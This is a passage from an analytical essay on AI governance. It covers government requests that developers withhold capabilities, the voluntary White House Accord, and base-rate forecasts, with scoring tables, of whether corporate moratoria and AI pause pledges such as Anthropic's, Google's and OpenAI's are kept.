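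A short delay could still help defenders. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. If a Chinese developer needed only 90 days from early December to find the same weaknesses, it would have them in March, when some of that work might be unfinished. The 90-day figure describes models in general, though, so a particular mathematical discovery could come much earlier or later.

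The government can also go beyond a request, as it did in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Anthropic had already put the model on general release, so federal officials imposed a stricter limit than the developer had chosen. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime".

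The White House has publicly favoured self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page document asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

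The Accord is weak evidence that the government will support a slowdown. Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, though it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Its main practical value may be the outside evaluators. Amodei points out that the Accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

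### Does official interest make restraint last?

A government can restrain several rivals at once, which no single developer can do. If Reuters' sources are right, the NSA got three leading developers to stop the same research within a few months. Each could hold back with less fear that the other two would overtake it, and a promise that depends on competitors' restraint needs that assurance. None of the older moratoria had this help for long. Smith & Wesson's competitors stayed out of its agreement, and Amazon and Microsoft are still waiting for Congress to pass a law on face recognition. On this reading, government interest makes AI developers' restraint more likely to hold.

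The other reading is that restraint now depends on what the government wants, and the events of 2026 fit this one better. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to withhold a capability from others while the department's leadership was punishing the company for limiting the military's own use of Claude. Officials supported restraint when it kept a dangerous capability from adversaries but opposed it when it applied to themselves. Smith & Wesson's experience also shows that a new administration can abandon an arrangement even after the company has suffered for it.

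Informal requests are especially fragile because nobody has to announce when one ends, and outsiders cannot easily check who complied. The state laws are more durable because a legislature or court would have to act to remove them, but they protect disclosure much better than any particular decision to withhold a capability.

Some critics object to leaving the decision with companies. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. His main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by Anthropic have no such power. Karpf also expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they are checking, and thinks evaluators who earned Anthropic salaries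 would depend on people invested in its success. He likens the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal.

Karpf is right that a company that sets its own limits can also remove them. But he overstates the disagreement when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, three months before Karpf's article, Amodei proposed rules based on aviation regulation, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. In November he outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems improving their successors.

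Anthropic would still help shape those rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The accusation is plausible, because a large developer can afford testing that a small one might not be able to, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

Officials could also use a power to block models against a developer they dislike. Amodei would limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has a direct interest in that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon, but so does any developer that might refuse a government customer.

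## How often moratoria have held and what that predicts for AI pause pledges

One way to judge whether an AI developer will keep a promise to pause is to count how often companies have kept similar promises. Forecasters call this the outside view. They choose a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and work out how often the outcome occurred in it before adjusting for what is special about the new case. This protects them from being won over by a detailed story about why this company is different.

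Any pledge belongs to many classes, and the choice of class can decide the forecast. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready was a corporate promise to withhold a product. It was also a commitment in an AI safety policy, and it put the company's main source of income at risk. Pfizer's restriction on execution drugs was a promise to withhold a product too, but it cost Pfizer almost nothing. Companies have mostly kept promises like Pfizer's, but they have often weakened the commitments in their AI safety policies.

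### Scoring rules

Someone who already knows how a case ended can easily bend the definitions to suit it, so the rules come first.

- A pledge is a company's public statement that it will not supply a product, or will not supply it to certain buyers or for certain uses, because of what people might do with it. This leaves out legal bans, staged releases such as GPT-2's, and Colt's 2019 suspension of civilian rifle production, which Colt explained by its full order book.
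- The company has *kept* the pledge if it still follows it after five years. Stock that leaks to a refused buyer against the company's will does not count against it.
- It has *narrowed* the pledge if it still follows part of it but allows something that an ordinary reader of the announcement would have thought it ruled out.
- It has *dropped* the pledge if it withdrew it or began supplying what it had promised not to.

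All older pledges are scored at five years so that they can be compared over the same period. Some failed later, so each pledge also gets a score for its latest known position. The last column of the table shows whether the refused users went without a comparable product for most of the first five years.

| Pledge | After five years | Latest known position | Did refused users go without? |
|---|---|---|---|
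| Monsanto, sterile seeds (1999) | Kept | Narrowed | Yes |
| Smith & Wesson, sales only through approved dealers (2000) | Dropped | Dropped | No |
| Hospira, thiopental (2011) | Kept | Kept | No |
| Lundbeck, pentobarbital for executions (2011) | Kept | Kept | Partly |
| Pfizer, seven drugs for executions (2016) | Kept | Kept | Partly |
| Dick's, assault-style rifles (2018) | Kept | Kept | No |
| Axon, face recognition on body cameras (2019) | Kept | Dropped | Mostly |
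| Walmart, handgun ammunition (2019) | Kept | Kept | No |
| IBM, face recognition (2020) | Narrowed | Narrowed | No |
| Amazon, face recognition for police (2020) | Narrowed | Narrowed | No |
| Microsoft, face recognition for US police (2020) | Kept | Kept | No |

Several of these scores are debatable. Amazon promised only one year, so a literal reader could say it kept its word and then did more. IBM's letter covered only general-purpose products, and its later British contract may fit that wording. But Crockford and Takei of the American Civil Liberties Union, writing in 2021, took IBM to have promised to stop making and selling face recognition altogether, which the contract does not fit. Monsanto never sold a sterile seed, but its score changes because it later restated the promise as covering only food crops. Lundbeck sold its drug within months but passed the restriction on to the buyer.

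Ten of the 11 companies kept at least part of their pledge for five years, but the last column shows only two cases in which the users they refused mostly went without the product. One of those products, sterile seeds, might never have reached farmers anyway.

### Three AI pledges that ended

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military, and dozens resigned in May. In June Google said it would not pursue projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

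Google's promise lasted almost six years and eight months, long enough to count as kept on the five-year test. On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and removed the promise, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, doesn't mention the removal. In it, Google cites a global competition for leadership in AI and argues that democracies should lead. Instead of listing things it would not build, Google promises to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" in each case.

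OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted those words in a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change. The new policy still forbade using the service to develop or use weapons, but a spokesman said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old ban may not have prevented much military use. OpenAI had declined to say in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its site suggested that US military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI began selling access to its models only in 2020, so the ban lasted less than five years and counts as dropped.

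Both companies were working for the Pentagon soon afterwards. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 under which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each build prototypes for the military for up to $200 million. Google signed about five months after removing its promise. In May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). The timing suggests that the promise had become expensive to keep, though a contract doesn't prove that Google has built a weapon.

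Anthropic's pause pledge lasted about two years and five months, until February 2026.

### How AI firms have done on smaller promises

Three dropped pledges are too few to show how AI companies usually behave. Researchers have also scored the companies on longer lists of commitments, most of which are promises to do something, such as test models, rather than to withhold anything.

The largest such exercise scored companies on eight commitments they made to the White House from July 2023. The commitments are not legally binding, and no independent body enforces them (*Fixed or just hidden?*, 2026). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest,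 at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

That 53% is not the chance that a company keeps a promise. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for undisclosed actions, although most of the commitments did not require disclosure. This probably explains part of the very low score for protecting model weights, on which 11 companies got zero, since firms have good reason to keep security measures secret. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The study also can't show whether a company acted because of its commitment or would have done the same anyway.

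The commitments companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to a pause pledge. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below them. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 that have published one.

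That leaves eight of 20 companies that had not met the easiest part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same figure. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu among those without a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise.

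A published framework commits a company to little if its wording is loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider pausing, so vague pledges can make its record look better than it is.

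Companies also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 536 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. The companies weakened 230 of them (43%), removed them or moved them to another document. Anthropic did this to 56 of 69 in its February 2026 revision. The companies also added 173 new commitments. On Zhu's strict test, a reader of the company's own account of the changes would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The 43% is still a useful warning, because it comes from hundreds of commitments and describes the effect of a single revision, and Anthropic has revised its policy many times.

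### The base rate

A simple estimate of the chance that the next pledge holds is

(kept + 1) / (total + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary kept pledge and one imaginary dropped pledge to the real ones. With no cases, it gives 50%. The correction stops a forecaster who has seen three out of three pledges kept from concluding that failure is impossible.

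If a narrowed pledge counts as kept, 10 of the 11 older pledges held for five years, and the estimate is 11/13, or 85%. Adding the three AI pledges, of which only Google's lasted five years, lowers the estimate to 12/16, or 75%.

| How pledges count | 11 older pledges | With the three AI pledges |
|---|---|---|
| After five years, narrowed counts as kept | 85% | 75% |
| The same, with the face recognition pledges of June 2020 as one event | 82% | 71% |
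| After five years, narrowed counts as dropped | 69% | 63% |
| Latest known position, narrowed counts as kept | 77% | 63% |
| Latest known position, narrowed counts as dropped | 54% | 44% |

There is a good case for treating the three companies' June 2020 pledges as one event, because the same protests prompted them all. Crockford and Takei recall that civil rights groups asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to governments in May 2018 and made the same request of Microsoft the next year. Both companies refused until the protests. The three pledges therefore provide little more evidence about how companies behave than a single pledge would.

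Merging the three barely changes the estimate, because all of them count as kept in that row. If narrowed pledges count as dropped, merging raises the estimate for the older cases from 69% to 73%, because two failures and one success become a single failure. The definition of success changes the estimate far more. For the same 11 companies, the estimate is 85% if success means still honouring some of the pledge five years later, and 54% if it means still honouring all of it today.

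The estimate for refused users is lower still. Counting sterile seeds and body cameras as the two successes gives 3/13, or 23%.

### Why the figures are weaker than they look

Even if the 11 older pledges were independent and fairly chosen, the 85% estimate would be imprecise. The same reasoning gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 66% and 97%.

The pledges in the table are not a representative sample. People remember pledges that campaigners fought for, and those campaigners then watch the company, which probably makes such pledges last longer than obscure ones. The estimate also depends heavily on which pledges are counted. The table has three drug companies, but every approved maker of potential execution drugs had declared its opposition by 2016. Adding 20 more of these makers, and assuming that all kept their word, would raise the estimate from 85% to 94% without telling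 us anything new about AI.

The AI pledges have the opposite bias. A pledge made in 2023 can't yet have lasted five years, so it can be counted now only if it has failed. The three AI pledges alone, judged by their latest positions, give 1/5, or 20%. But Meta has kept its Voicebox speech model private since 2023, and Anthropic has held to its limits on military use of Claude. Counting those two as kept so far, which is debatable, more than doubles the figure to 3/7, or 43%.

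The scores would also vary between readers. Two of Wang's team separately scored every question yes or no and disagreed on about a quarter of them, and "narrowed" is harder to judge than a yes-or-no question.

The most serious flaw is that few of these companies had much reason to break their promises. Dick's gave up around 3% of a year's revenue, and no company in the table is known to have given up a larger share and kept its pledge. Hospira and Microsoft lost almost nothing. Their records show that companies keep promises that cost them little, which helps predict what a developer will do about voice cloning but is little help in predicting what it will do about its main product.

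Anthropic's pause pledge was never tested either. The company had its stricter safeguards in place when it decided it needed them, and then withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It is fair to count the pledge as dropped, but we can't infer from that whether Anthropic would have paused.

A developer can also put off the test by changing what triggers it. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy required a special safety argument once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. The February 2026 version removed that threshold and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Google DeepMind made a similar threshold vaguer. Zhu found that the old text referred to AI research going substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x", while the new text mentions only "historical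 rates". Without a number, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

### Has any company paused its main product?

None of the 11 older companies stopped selling the product that provided most of its income. Smith & Wesson came closest, because its agreement covered how it sold all its handguns. Axon withheld a feature from its body cameras but kept selling the cameras.

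Most companies that depended on a disputed product made no pledge. Clearview kept selling face recognition to police, and Delta and Pine Land kept working on sterile seeds. The table omits such companies because they had no pledge to score, so it overstates how willing companies are to give up a product they need.

The closest reference class for a long pause in frontier development contains at most one case, Smith & Wesson. The formula gives 1/3 if that case is included and 50%, its starting value, if it isn't, but neither figure is reliable with so little data.

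OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 suggest that a developer can carry out a short pause it has already decided on. A developer that promises years in advance to stop for as long as safety requires is committing to much more.

### Is frontier AI a special case?

One could argue that the older pledges are too optimistic a guide to how AI pledges will do. A developer that pauses can lose customers to its rivals, a risk Pfizer did not face in refusing to supply prisons. A pause pledge also gets harder to keep each year because the models become more valuable, as Google seems to have found with military work. The AI record fits this argument, since all three pledges ended within seven years, two of them in under five.

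There are also reasons to expect AI pause pledges to hold better than past moratoria. Many people who build frontier models believe that a bad enough failure could harm everyone, including them, whereas a drug maker's executives were in no danger from an execution. Developers depend on a small number of highly skilled staff who can leave, which gave Google's employees enough power to win a pledge in 2018, though not enough to save it in 2025. And Anthropic showed in its dispute with the Pentagon that it will accept a real loss for a principle. But the company could still sell its models to nearly everyone else and keep training new ones, so the dispute is better evidence about end-use restrictions than about a pause.

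Government action could change the forecast more than any of this. If a law or an enforceable agreement bound every leading developer, the record of voluntary corporate promises would be the wrong basis for the forecast.

Older cases are a reasonable guide to whether an AI developer will keep a promise to withhold a side product or refuse a particular use. A fair estimate is a 45% to 85% chance that the promise still stands after five years or more, with the lower end applying if it must stand in full. No such range is justified for a voluntary promise to stop frontier development for many months while rivals continue, because no past case is close enough. The evidence does suggest that the chance is lower, since such a promise would cost far more than any that a company in the table has kept, and the company could rewrite it before having to act on it. A forecaster who has to name a number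 should therefore go below 44%, the lowest figure in the table of base rates, and present it as a personal judgement.
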